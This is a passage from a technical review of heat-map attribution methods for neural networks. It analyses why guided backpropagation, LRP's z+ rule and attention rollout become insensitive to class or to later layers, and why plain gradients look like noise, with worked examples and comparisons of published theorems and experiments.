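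Nie and colleagues state the approximation more strongly, as if a neuron wins *exactly* when it is on. This fails when two neurons in a window of four are on, since only one can win. Having only winners that are on is enough for recovery. But some windows have no neuron on, and widening the layer doesn't remove them, so DeconvNet never recovers the image perfectly. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in its maps.

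The explanation fits what Springenberg and colleagues had seen in a trained network. After training, they replaced its strides (the steps by which a filter skips positions) with 2 × 2 max pooling, which gave DeconvNet a record of where each maximum occurred. DeconvNet failed completely without that record, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without it.

### Tests of width and patch size

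Nie and colleagues tested the theorem on an ImageNet photograph of a tabby cat, 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. Their convolutional network had 256 random filters of size 7 × 7 × 3, moved in steps of two pixels. Guided backpropagation returned a recognizable cat, while plain gradients and DeconvNet returned noise. Adding max pooling made the cat appear in DeconvNet's map too. In a dense network with 4,096 hidden neurons, where every neuron is connected to every pixel, all three methods returned noise.

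They then varied the width. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and an image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the dense network recovered the cat less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The ratio p/N doesn't explain this result by itself. It is 12,288/70,000, or about 0.18, for the dense network and 147/64, or about 2.3, for the convolutional one, so the dense network should have the smaller error per patch. Overlap between patches probably compensates for much of this difference. With 7 × 7 filters and steps of two, each pixel lies in about 12 patches, and adding their contributions averages the noise a second time. The larger image also helps, because the eye smooths noise over neighbouring pixels.

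He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, found the same dependence on width and filter size with a different procedure. They sent images through a random convolutional network and then through a second random network that returned an output of the original image size. The output became more similar to the original as they raised the number of channels from 4 to 2,048, and less similar as they enlarged the filters. Because the second network has its own random weights, it can recover only local brightness, not colour. Guided backpropagation sends its signals back through the same filters that processed the image, so it also keeps the sign of each pixel value.

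### Deeper random networks

In a random VGG-16, both guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that this happens because the signal arriving at the first convolutional layer is still approximately independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, so it can take the place of the v's in the three-layer proof.

Their argument neglects each weight's influence on whether its neuron is on, which is tiny in a wide layer. But guided backpropagation lets only positive signals through, so the neglected terms all have the same sign, and in a layer about as wide as the one below it, their sum is comparable to the noise. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) also point out, in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, that once the signal has become similar to a layer's activations, the two are no longer independent,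 so the three-layer proof can't simply be repeated one layer further down.

They replace the step with a theorem about a single hidden layer whose weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. They prove that a backward signal proportional to the layer's activations gives a map at least as similar to the input as the map from a signal with independent, identically distributed entries. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between map and image, which they call alignment.

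A two-neuron example shows why. Suppose the weight vectors w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal unit vectors and the input is 3w₁ + w₂, so the activations are 3 and 1. Sending back the signal (3, 1) recovers the input exactly, with a cosine of 1. Sending back (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂, whose cosine with the input is 4/√20, or about 0.89. Recovery in the upper layers thus improves recovery in the lower ones, so the result for random VGG-16 is less surprising than Nie and colleagues' independence argument would suggest.

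This is not yet a proof for deep networks. The theorem covers only a perfectly aligned signal and a random one, not the cases in between. Its orthogonality premise also conflicts with the requirement for many filters, because a p-dimensional space can contain at most p orthogonal vectors. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so they can't all be orthogonal. But in later layers, each filter has many more weights than the layer has filters, and random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

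To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues started from the plain gradient and switched VGG-16 to guided backpropagation one layer at a time, from the top down. As more layers switched, alignment with the image rose in both the random and pretrained networks, but it stayed much lower in the pretrained one.

### What survives training

In a trained VGG-16, the maps keep the outlines of objects and lose much of the background. Nie and colleagues give a rough two-part argument for this case but no proof.

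Unlike random filters, trained filters don't point in all directions, so parts of the image are missing from the map. In the first layer, many filters respond to edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and disappears from the map. Later layers remove further patterns. He et al. provide separate evidence that training discards parts of the image. When they trained networks to reconstruct pictures from the layers of VGG-16, the error grew much faster with depth for the pretrained VGG-16 than for a random one.

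Nie and colleagues also argue that the choice of class makes no difference to the map. They picked two neurons in the first dense layer of the trained VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were very similar. They infer that guided backpropagation from any neuron in that layer produces nearly the same map, whichever mixture of neurons a class selects. This inference is weak because a histogram shows which weights occur but not where. For example, the weight vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have identical histograms but respond to opposite patterns.

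The experiments are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen logits and measured the distance between them. In both the random and the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the plain gradient. This shows that the first two methods hardly depend on the class. The larger distance for gradients doesn't show that they locate the evidence for a class, since two maps of unrelated noise would also be far apart.

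They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the trained network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, but the other two stayed almost the same.

In partly trained networks, the filtering depended on the convolutional layers. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights from the first layer up and left the rest random, guided backpropagation removed more of the background with each trained convolutional block. Once all five blocks were trained, loading trained weights into the dense layers made almost no further difference. They also randomized one layer of the trained network at a time. A random first layer blurred the map, a random layer in the third block brought back much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth block changed little.

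A fixed edge detector produces similar pictures, though it doesn't remove the background. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested whether heat maps change when the weights are randomized, also found that the maps for a single random convolution resemble edge detection.

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided-backpropagation maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues disagree. They argue that the map retains the parts of the image that activate the network, which are the parts it uses to decide, although the map does not score pixels. They fed the maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For some images, the evidence for the class stayed close to that from the original, and the network had classified these images correctly more often than the others. A map can therefore contain information the classifier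 uses and still be useless for finding out why it chose one class over another, which is what matters if the classifier is suspected of recognizing huskies by the snow.

### ResNet-50 and the grid textures

Nie and colleagues' evidence for ResNet-50 is a short appendix with maps of the tabby cat from a random and a trained network. The maps generally resemble those from VGG-16 but also have grid-like textures. Nie and colleagues conjecture that skip connections cause the textures and leave the analysis to future work. Their argument about classes would need changes to apply to ResNet-50, because it relies on VGG-16's first large dense layer and ResNet-50 has no such layer.

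Strides are a more likely cause. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves in steps of two over a 16 × 16 image. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output forms a regular grid regardless of the image, with −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else.

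ResNet-50 has a more extreme case in its 1 × 1 convolutions with a stride of 2, which serve as the learned projections on its skip connections wherever the image shrinks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that these convolutions use only a quarter of the positions, so only that quarter receives any signal in the backward pass. Nie and colleagues may therefore have identified the right layers for the wrong reason.

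In a trained ResNet-50, Herdt and colleagues replaced every strided convolution except the first with smoother downsampling and kept the skip connections. The checkerboard noise in the gradients decreased, while accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 percent.

Max pooling also adds noise. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that max pooling left checkerboard patterns in the gradients of both trained and untrained ResNet-50s, and that average pooling reduced them. But VGG-16 has more max-pooling layers than the standard ResNet-50, so max pooling doesn't easily explain textures that Nie and colleagues noticed only in ResNet-50. Both groups studied methods other than guided backpropagation, but guided backpropagation sends its signals through the same strided convolutions and should pick up the same grid.

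### Other weight distributions and other rules

The three-layer proof assumes more about the filters than it needs to. The perpendicular parts cancel whenever the distribution of filters is isotropic, meaning that it looks the same from every direction. Zheng and colleagues prove the recovery theorem under this weaker assumption and extend it to every method that deletes part of the backward signal in a way that increases the signal's dot product with the layer's activations.

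Guided backpropagation belongs to this family, as does RectGrad, which passes a signal on only if its product with the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) proves that RectGrad with a threshold of zero equals guided backpropagation times the input, with negative scores removed at the end. Zheng and colleagues also place deep Taylor decomposition and the variant of LRP that follows only positive contributions in this family. LRP's epsilon rule, which equals gradient × input on ReLU networks, deletes nothing. In a random VGG-16, the maps from all four methods resembled the image as long as Zheng and colleagues left out the final multiplication by the input that some of the methods use.

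They then tested the assumptions of their theorem about aligned signals. In the random VGG-16, the weight vectors within each layer were nearly orthogonal and had almost equal lengths. In the pretrained network, the cosines between them were higher and their lengths varied more. Its weights are also not isotropic, since trained filters favour certain patterns. These violations are consistent with the weaker image recovery after training, but other differences between the two networks could also contribute.

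Zheng and colleagues varied isotropy more directly by comparing three kinds of random weights. They used Gaussian weights and weights spread evenly over a ring, which are isotropic but not Gaussian. They also used weights with each entry drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are not isotropic because a square or cube extends further towards its corners. On VGG-16, the ring weights matched the Gaussian ones. The uniform weights gave clearly lower alignment and distorted the colours, although the picture remained visible.

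The theorem of Nie and colleagues has Gaussian weights as a sufficient condition and doesn't cover other weights, so Zheng and colleagues are unfair to present the ring as a failed prediction of the Gaussian theory. The poor result for uniform weights is harder to explain. In two dimensions, the average of the uniform filters that respond to the patch (2, 1) points along (11, 4) instead of (11, 5.5), an error of less than 7 degrees. For larger patches in which no pixel dominates, the error is smaller still, by the central limit theorem. Non-isotropic weights in one layer therefore can't explain a large gap, which must come from errors that build up over many layers or from some other difference between the networks.

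He et al. found that the weight distribution hardly affected their reconstructions of images from random VGG-16 features. The reconstructions looked the same for uniform, logistic, Laplace and most Gaussian weights, but He et al. had trained the reconstructing network, so it could adapt to each distribution.

### Large patches and GELU

Vision transformers cut an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, much larger than the filters of a convolutional network. The table applies p/ε² with ε = 0.1 and all hidden factors set to 1. Nie and colleagues calculate only the 3 × 3 × 3 case, for which they give roughly a thousand filters. The other rows were calculated for this report.

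| Layer that reads the image | p | p/ε² | Actual width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 3 × 3 × 3 filters | 27 | 2,700 | 64 |
| Three-layer test network, 7 × 7 × 3 filters | 147 | 14,700 | 256 |
| Vision transformer, 16 × 16 × 3 patches | 768 | 76,800 | 768 in the common "Base" size |
| Dense test network, 64 × 64 × 3 image | 12,288 | 1,228,800 | 70,000 |

The vision transformer needs about 28 times as many filters as VGG-16 for the same guarantee. But p/ε² is an upper bound on the number required, so guided backpropagation may still recover the image with fewer filters. It did so in VGG-16 and the three-layer test network, which both have far fewer filters than this bound.

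Two other features of the vision transformer are stronger reasons to doubt recovery than the bound is. Its patches don't overlap, so each pixel lies in only one patch and the second round of averaging is missing. The layer that reads the patches also has no activation function directly after it, so its filters don't switch on or off, and the proof relies on that switching to recover the image.

The activation function inside the transformer's blocks is usually GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The backward pass multiplies the signal by GELU's derivative, which *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives as Φ(z) + z · exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). A ReLU's derivative is always 0 or 1, so guided backpropagation gives the same result whether it removes negative signals before or after this multiplication. GELU's derivative is about −0.08 at z = −1,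 which turns a positive signal negative. Applying guided backpropagation to a GELU network therefore requires deciding when to remove negative signals and whether to keep the true derivative.

Related methods use different rules. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the derivative with Φ(z/τ), where τ sets how gradually the gate opens. *DAVE* (2026) writes GELU as the input times the gate Φ(z), which is about 0.16 at z = −1. *HiLRP* (2026) assigns GELU an "identity rule" within LRP. None of these is guided backpropagation, so anyone publishing a heat map under that name for a GELU network needs to state which rule produced it.

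Replacing ReLU with GELU would not by itself prevent recovery in the three-layer network. If the rule removes negative signals first and then multiplies by GELU's derivative, the perpendicular parts still cancel, because that derivative depends only on w · y. For a patch of length 1 and weights with standard deviation 1, the average filter again points along the patch. Its length is about 0.42, compared with 0.40 for ReLU.

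## Relevance rules that lose information about later layers

The recovery theorem for guided backpropagation needs random weights, but a second theorem about insensitive heat maps also covers trained networks because it depends only on the signs of the numbers in the backward pass. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves that if every layer of the backward pass multiplies by a matrix without negative entries, the result depends less and less on where the pass started. The last layers of a classifier decide between the classes, but in the limit they can change only the scale of the heat map. Since software rescales heat maps for display, a user would see the same picture for every class.

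### The z⁺ rule

The theorem applies to the z⁺ rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance only along positive contributions. With t⁺ = max(0, t), neuron i receives

R_i = Σ_j [(w_ij a_i)⁺ / Σ_k (w_kj a_k)⁺] R_j.

In the two-neuron network from the first section, both neurons have a relevance of 4 at the input (3, 1). The first receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The epsilon rule splits its relevance into 6 and −2, but the z⁺ rule gives all 4 to x₁. The second neuron receives 3 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, and both rules split its relevance into 3 and 1. The total scores for x₁ and x₂ are 9 and −1 under the epsilon rule, and 7 and 1 under the z⁺ rule. Both pairs sum to the output of 8, but the z⁺ scores don't show that x₂ lowers the first neuron's activation.

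The LRP variant with α = 1 and β = 0 (explained below), Excitation BP and deep Taylor decomposition all use this rule. Deep Taylor decomposition uses other rules for layers whose inputs can be negative, such as the first layer, which receives the image, but those rules are also designed to give non-negative results.

### Why the cone narrows

Let Z_l be the matrix for layer l whose column j contains the shares of neuron j's relevance that go to each neuron below. The heat map is then Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Z_n r, where r is the relevance at the top and layer 1 is nearest the input.

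Column j of the partial product C = Z₁ ⋯ Z_k is the heat map that results from giving neuron j in layer k a relevance of 1 and all the other neurons 0. Multiplying C by the next matrix, Z_{k+1}, replaces these columns with mixtures of them, with non-negative weights.

If we draw the columns as arrows from the origin, they span a cone. A mixture with non-negative weights can't point outside the cone, so the new arrows span a cone that lies inside the old one. If the cone keeps narrowing, all the arrows end up pointing in one direction, c. The product then has rank one, meaning that it can be written as C = cγᵀ for some list of numbers γ. Whatever relevance v arrives from above, the result is

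Cv = c (γ · v),

which is the fixed map c multiplied by a single number. That number can be negative, in which case the map changes sign.

Suppose that every layer has the matrix A with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The relevance maps for the two top neurons start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ by (1, −1). After one layer, the maps are the columns of A, which differ by (0.5, −0.5), so each layer halves the difference. After two layers, they are (0.70, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.55), which differ by 0.25 in each entry. After ten layers, the difference is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the map is almost exactly (0.6, 0.4) whichever of the two top neurons we set out to explain.

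A simplified skip connection averages A with the identity matrix, so half of the relevance bypasses the layer. The columns become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.85), and each layer keeps 0.75 of the difference, which slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. After ten layers, 0.75¹⁰ or about 0.056 of the difference remains, and after about 24 layers, 0.001 remains.

### The conditions of the theorem

Sixt and colleagues consider an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that converges to a limit. They exclude limits with a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a nonzero entry in both, which here means that two neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate sets of neurons.

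The proof uses the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Mixing can't widen this angle, so its cosine never falls. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, it approaches a limit. If that limit were below 1, then outside the excluded cases, infinitely many layers would each raise the cosine by at least a fixed factor, eventually pushing it past 1. The limit is therefore 1, and all the columns approach the same direction.

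Orthogonal columns have to be excluded because the identity matrix has them, and multiplying by it any number of times changes nothing. Skip connections can approach this case. If the blocks contribute less with depth, so that layer n removes only 1/n² of the difference, starting at n = 2, then half of the difference remains after infinitely many layers. Convergence still occurred in the example above because the skip connection's share stayed fixed at one half.

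Convolutions also come close to the excluded case. A 1 × 1 convolution never mixes positions, so neurons at different positions have orthogonal columns at any depth, and convergence happens only among the channels at each position. A 3 × 3 convolution mixes neighbouring positions, but distant ones remain separate until the relevance has passed through several layers. Relevance from opposite corners first reaches a common position after three such layers on a 7 × 7 map and after 112 on a 224 × 224 map. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect slower convergence across the image in convolutional layers than in dense ones.

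Another gap in the theorem is that it gives no rate of convergence. Real networks are finite, and a matrix product that eventually converges may still be far from its limit after 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues fill this gap with a simulation in which they multiplied random non-negative matrices with the channel numbers of VGG-16, treating each convolution as 1 × 1. The columns converged exponentially fast and were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

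### Measuring convergence in trained networks

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues developed a test called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the relevance at a high layer with two random Gaussian vectors, propagate both down to the input, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them at every layer. A cosine of 1 means the layers in between have erased the difference in direction. For each network, they used 200 validation images and five random vectors per image.

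In convolutional layers, the measure compares the two vectors separately at each position and takes the median. It therefore captures whether the channels at a position have converged, but ignores differences in scale between positions. The similarity could be 1 everywhere even if the relevance map is brighter on the left for one class and on the right for another.

The test covered trained versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer CIFAR-10 network (four convolutional and two dense layers). Every method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although LRP with the unusually large values α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999. This is the clearest evidence that the theorem's reliance on infinite depth matters little in practice.

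The heat maps also barely depended on the class. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were almost indistinguishable.

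LRP-z is the epsilon rule with ε set to zero. On a ReLU network it equals gradient × input, and its matrices contain negative entries. A combination of columns with negative weights can lie outside the cone that the columns span. For example, 1.5 times (0.8, 0.2) minus 0.5 times (0.3, 0.7) is (1.05, −0.05), which is outside the cone spanned by those two columns.

DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts, but its rule for linear layers lets each flow into the other through negative weights. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange matters by removing it. Without the exchange, the positive account passes through a chain of non-negative matrices, and the negative one through a chain that behaves in the same way. The modified DeepLIFT converged, as the theorem predicts, and was among the fastest methods to do so. (On ResNet-50, numerical instability spoiled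 its results in the lowest layers.)

### What is proved and what is only measured

The measurements cover more methods than the theorem does. LRP's αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. With the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, the matrices have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the measured cosine still reached 0.99. Negative entries can therefore allow a method to avoid convergence, but they don't guarantee that it will. Sixt and colleagues note that the maps become rather noisy when α and β are large enough to prevent convergence.

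PatternNet and PatternAttribution replace or modify the weights in the backward pass. PatternNet estimates each neuron's pattern, the input direction that carries the signal, by multiplying the neuron's weight vector by the covariance matrix of the inputs. Repeating this multiplication many times would turn every vector toward the direction in which the inputs vary most. A single multiplication turns them part of the way, so different neurons tend to have similar patterns. In almost all of VGG-16's pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, which indicates one dominant direction.

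PatternAttribution multiplies these patterns entry by entry with the weights. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the result converges. They rely on measurements from a single set of pattern matrices and list this as a limitation.

| Method | Measured convergence | Theoretical support |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule | Among the fastest | The theorem on non-negative matrices |
| PatternNet | Among the fastest | An argument from how it estimates patterns |
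| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential | No proof |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 | No proof |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | Strong on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 | No proof |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | At least 0.99 | Outside the theorem, since their backward pass is not linear |
| LRP-z, DeepLIFT | None | Negative entries, or exchange between positive and negative relevance |

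Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. People have no correct heat maps to compare with, so they can easily blame a strange map on the network. The usual image collections also show one main object per picture, so a map that ignores the class will still tend to highlight the right object. Such a map is good enough for some purposes. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features may predict the disease without any competing evidence for another class.

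### Mixing rules in VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Some users of LRP apply LRP-z in the dense layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this makes the heat maps respond to changes in the upper layers. There is no convergence in the three dense layers, and the first of them has separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the map below, so the distribution of relevance across the image can differ between classes. Convergence begins in the convolutional layers, where the αβ rule applies. The dense layers can therefore make a region brighter or darker, but they can't change which details stand out within it.

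The same mixture doesn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. Global average pooling passes the same gradient to all 49 positions of the final 7 × 7 feature map, so the relevance for a class can differ between positions only through the channels active at each one. The αβ rule then mixes these channels, and because the feature map is so small, a few 3 × 3 convolutions also mix its positions. Sixt and colleagues found that the attribution maps still converged across the whole image. The mixture therefore works on VGG-16 because of its large dense layers, which ResNet-50 lacks.

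Two other remedies change only the top of the backward pass. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Contrastive Excitation BP introduces negative entries in the last dense layer. Both make the maps more sensitive to the class, but the layers below still converge. Sixt and colleagues expect Contrastive Excitation BP to lose this sensitivity on a network with more dense layers.

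### Removing weights instead of randomizing them

Zheng and colleagues object that non-negative matrices can't be the general explanation for insensitivity to later layers, because guided backpropagation and RectGrad are just as insensitive without them. They attribute the insensitivity to alignment with the image, which random weights leave intact. If they are right, changing the upper layers in a way that destroys this alignment should alter the attribution map.

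Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by setting most of the upper weights to zero. They kept 0.25 percent of the input neurons in the linear layer and only the first row and column of each kernel in the convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, whereas replacing the same weights with random Gaussian ones had much less effect. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers can affect the map.

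The point about guided backpropagation doesn't contradict the theorem, because non-negative matrices are a sufficient condition for insensitivity and other mechanisms can also produce it. Sixt and colleagues describe guided backpropagation as a different kind of failure and cite Nie and colleagues' analysis.

The removal experiment is a more serious challenge. If the lower layers had converged completely, changes to the layers above them, including removing weights, could alter only the scale of a z⁺ map. The experiment altered more than the scale, so the lower layers of VGG-16 cannot have converged across the whole image. But the theorem doesn't imply that they have, because convolutions converge first within each position and only later between positions. Deleting nearly all the inputs to a dense layer may leave many positions with no relevance, which would blank out parts of the map. Random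 weights spread relevance over all the positions and leave the map looking much as before.

Thinning the convolutional kernels also moves those layers closer to the excluded cases, since neurons with few remaining weights are more likely to have empty or orthogonal columns. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that upper layers can never matter in a real network, but not the theorem. Sixt and colleagues are more careful than Zheng and colleagues suggest, and say that after finitely many layers, later matrices might still change the direction of the result. One could separate the two explanations by measuring at each position whether removal changes the relevance vector's direction or only its length.

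### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is an attribution method for transformers that also multiplies non-negative matrices. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights over all heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) to get one matrix A_l per layer. They then average A_l with the identity to account for the skip connection, and multiply over the layers:

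R = ½(I + A_L) ⋯ ½(I + A₂) · ½(I + A₁).

Row i of R gives the share of each input token in output token i. Every row sums to 1. Classifiers often read their prediction from one special token, and that token's row then serves as the heat map.

Rollout doesn't use the logits. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the method doesn't distinguish between classes, and applies it to vision transformers with the same equal weights. The remaining question is whether the later attention layers also lose their influence.

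Relevance rules lose information about later layers if the rows of R converge to a common row v. Each later layer replaces every row with a weighted average of the rows, and a weighted average of identical rows is the same row. Once the rows are identical, no attention pattern in a later layer can change the heat map.

The convergence has a short proof for full attention, where every token can attend to every other. Suppose there are n tokens and no attention weight is smaller than some fixed δ > 0. Any two rows of A_l then share at least nδ of their total weight, and any two rows of ½(I + A_l) share at least nδ/2. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest distance between rows by at most 1 − nδ/2. After L layers, the distance is at most (1 − nδ/2)^L of its original value, which tends to zero as L grows. If attention is spread evenly, δ = 1/n and each layer halves the distance.

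The fixed δ is essential because softmax weights, though always positive, could become ever smaller in deeper layers, and the product might then not converge. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua prove a similar bound in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) and also warn that it doesn't by itself guarantee convergence with depth. They also prove that the identity matrix limits how much a single layer can reduce the differences between rows. With 72 tokens, each layer's matrix must have two rows that differ by at least 49 percent of the largest possible distance.

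They measured the convergence in transformers trained to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, each with its own token. Their measure, the Dobrushin coefficient, is half the largest total difference between any two rows, so it is 1 if two rows have nothing in common and 0 if all rows are identical. It fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, an average factor of about 0.50 per additional layer, which is almost exactly the halving that evenly spread attention would produce. These coefficients are for rollout matrices averaged over the test set. The coefficient of an averaged matrix cannot exceed the average coefficient of the individual matrices, so the rows for a single person may differ more.

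As the rows converged with depth, the networks still explained between 68 and 70 percent of the variance in age. The convergence is therefore a property of rollout, not a sign that the deeper networks had stopped working.

Identical rows can still be informative, because v may weight some inputs more than others. It was less evenly distributed in the trained networks than in untrained ones. The evidence is mixed on whether v identifies the inputs that matter. Biccari and colleagues compared v's ranking of all 72 measurements with the ranking from an approximation to SHAP and found correlations close to zero, but the two methods shared at least half of their top six measurements on average.

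Abnar and Zuidema had better results with a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the rollout scores was 0.71 at the last layer, compared with 0.29 for that layer's raw attention. On a pretrained language model adapted to judge sentence sentiment, however, the rollout scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the input gradients.

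### Causal attention

Language models that generate text usually use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row in the rollout is (1, 0, …, 0) at every depth. If all rows converge to a common row, it must be this one, so in the limit all the weight in the heat map falls on the first token.

This follows from the definition of rollout, but again requires a minimum attention weight. If every token gives at least δ of its attention to the first token, each layer multiplies the largest share held by the other tokens by at most 1 − δ/2, so that share tends to zero as layers are added.

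The drift is noticeable long before the limit. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The average attended position is then halfway back to the first token. Averaging with the identity makes that a quarter of the way back, so each layer leaves three quarters of the distance to the first token. For a token 100 places after the first, the average position in the rollout is 75 places after the first token with one layer, and only about three with 12. Real attention isn't evenly spread, so these numbers are only a guide. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only transformers without causal attention, warn of the same bias toward the first tokens and recommend correcting for it.

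*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a different attribution method for transformers, tests rollout on causal models. Given an image followed by text, rollout produced large artifacts at the last two image patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask. This test doesn't confirm the deduction, because a drift toward the first token doesn't explain artifacts at the end of the image. Rollout did perform worse than AtMan on a set of photographs with marked objects, with an average precision of 43.6 versus 65.5 and a recall of 1.3 versus 13.7.

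### Rank collapse and what rollout leaves out

The tokens inside a transformer could also become identical, which would affect the network itself and not just a heat map. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove that this happens in networks of self-attention alone, without skip connections or the small dense networks between the attention layers. They call it rank collapse. Let res(X) be what remains of the token vectors X after subtracting the single vector that fits them all best. With H heads per layer, a bound β on the size of the weights and query vectors of length d, the remainder after L layers is at most

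(4βH / √d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L).

If the first factor is 1, a remainder of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Ordinary products of averaging matrices converge far more slowly, as in the earlier halving example. Self-attention converges faster because it computes its weights from the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, their attention weights do too, and the next layer mixes them more thoroughly. The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and tokens that are already similar, but Dong and colleagues observed it much more widely.

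Dong and colleagues prove that skip connections can prevent rank collapse, since for infinitely many choices of weights the remainder never shrinks at any depth. This existence result doesn't establish what trained networks do, and its simplest example sets the value weights W_V to zero so that attention contributes nothing. Dong and colleagues therefore also tested three pretrained language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 passages from Wikipedia biographies. Removing the skip connections caused rapid collapse in all three. They caution that the dense networks then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so the experiment may understate how much those networks help to prevent collapse.

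In rollout, by contrast, a skip connection with a fixed share only slows the convergence. The difference comes from the value weights, which rollout leaves out. For example, two tokens with the values 3 and 1 that spread their attention evenly both receive the average, 2. If the value weight is 1, the layer with its skip connection outputs 5 and 3, and the tokens become more alike relative to their size. If the value weight is −1, it outputs 1 and −1, and only the difference between the tokens is left. Rollout assigns both layers the same matrix, with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

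Dong and colleagues also decompose the network's output into paths, each passing through one attention head or the skip connection at every layer. A path contributes P X W, where P is the product of its attention matrices and W is the product of its value and output weights. Rollout averages over the same choices between attention and skip connection but drops every W, so all paths of the same length have equal influence.

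In a six-layer network, rollout gives about 9 percent of its weight to paths through exactly one attention layer and about two thirds to paths through three or more. Dong and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on three small tasks and tested paths of different lengths separately. Paths through a single attention layer had accuracies above 0.8 for memorizing labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding the outer points of a set, while long paths did little better than guessing. On these tasks, rollout would give most of its weight to paths that contribute little to the prediction.

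## Gradient maps as noise in random networks

Heat maps of the plain gradient often look like static, and two theorems about random networks suggest why. Nie and colleagues prove that a single gradient map resembles Gaussian noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves that the gradients at two different inputs are less correlated the deeper the network is. Neither theorem implies that the gradient is uninformative about the network's decision.

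### Noise in a three-layer network

Nie and colleagues use the same random three-layer network as in their proof that guided backpropagation recovers the input. In the plain gradient, no ReLU is applied to the top-layer weights v, which have mean zero and are independent of the filters w. The factor E[ReLU(v)] in the guided backpropagation proof therefore becomes E[v] = 0, which multiplies the factor containing the image by zero. The remaining sum of many independent random terms is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. After rescaling, each pixel's score is approximately an independent draw from the same Gaussian distribution, regardless of the image or class.

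The error in the published probability density, which was harmless for guided backpropagation, changes an intermediate result here. It adds a small term to the covariance that depends on the image patches. Nie and colleagues argue that the noise outweighs this image-dependent term, but a filter that is off contributes nothing, so the covariance of each term is half that of v · w in every direction. The correct covariance therefore has no image-dependent term, and the theorem holds in a slightly stronger form than the published proof shows.

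Extending the argument to deeper random networks is also better justified here than it was for guided backpropagation. The plain gradient propagates signals of both signs, so the terms the argument neglects largely cancel instead of adding up. In a random VGG-16, the gradient map was noise, as predicted.

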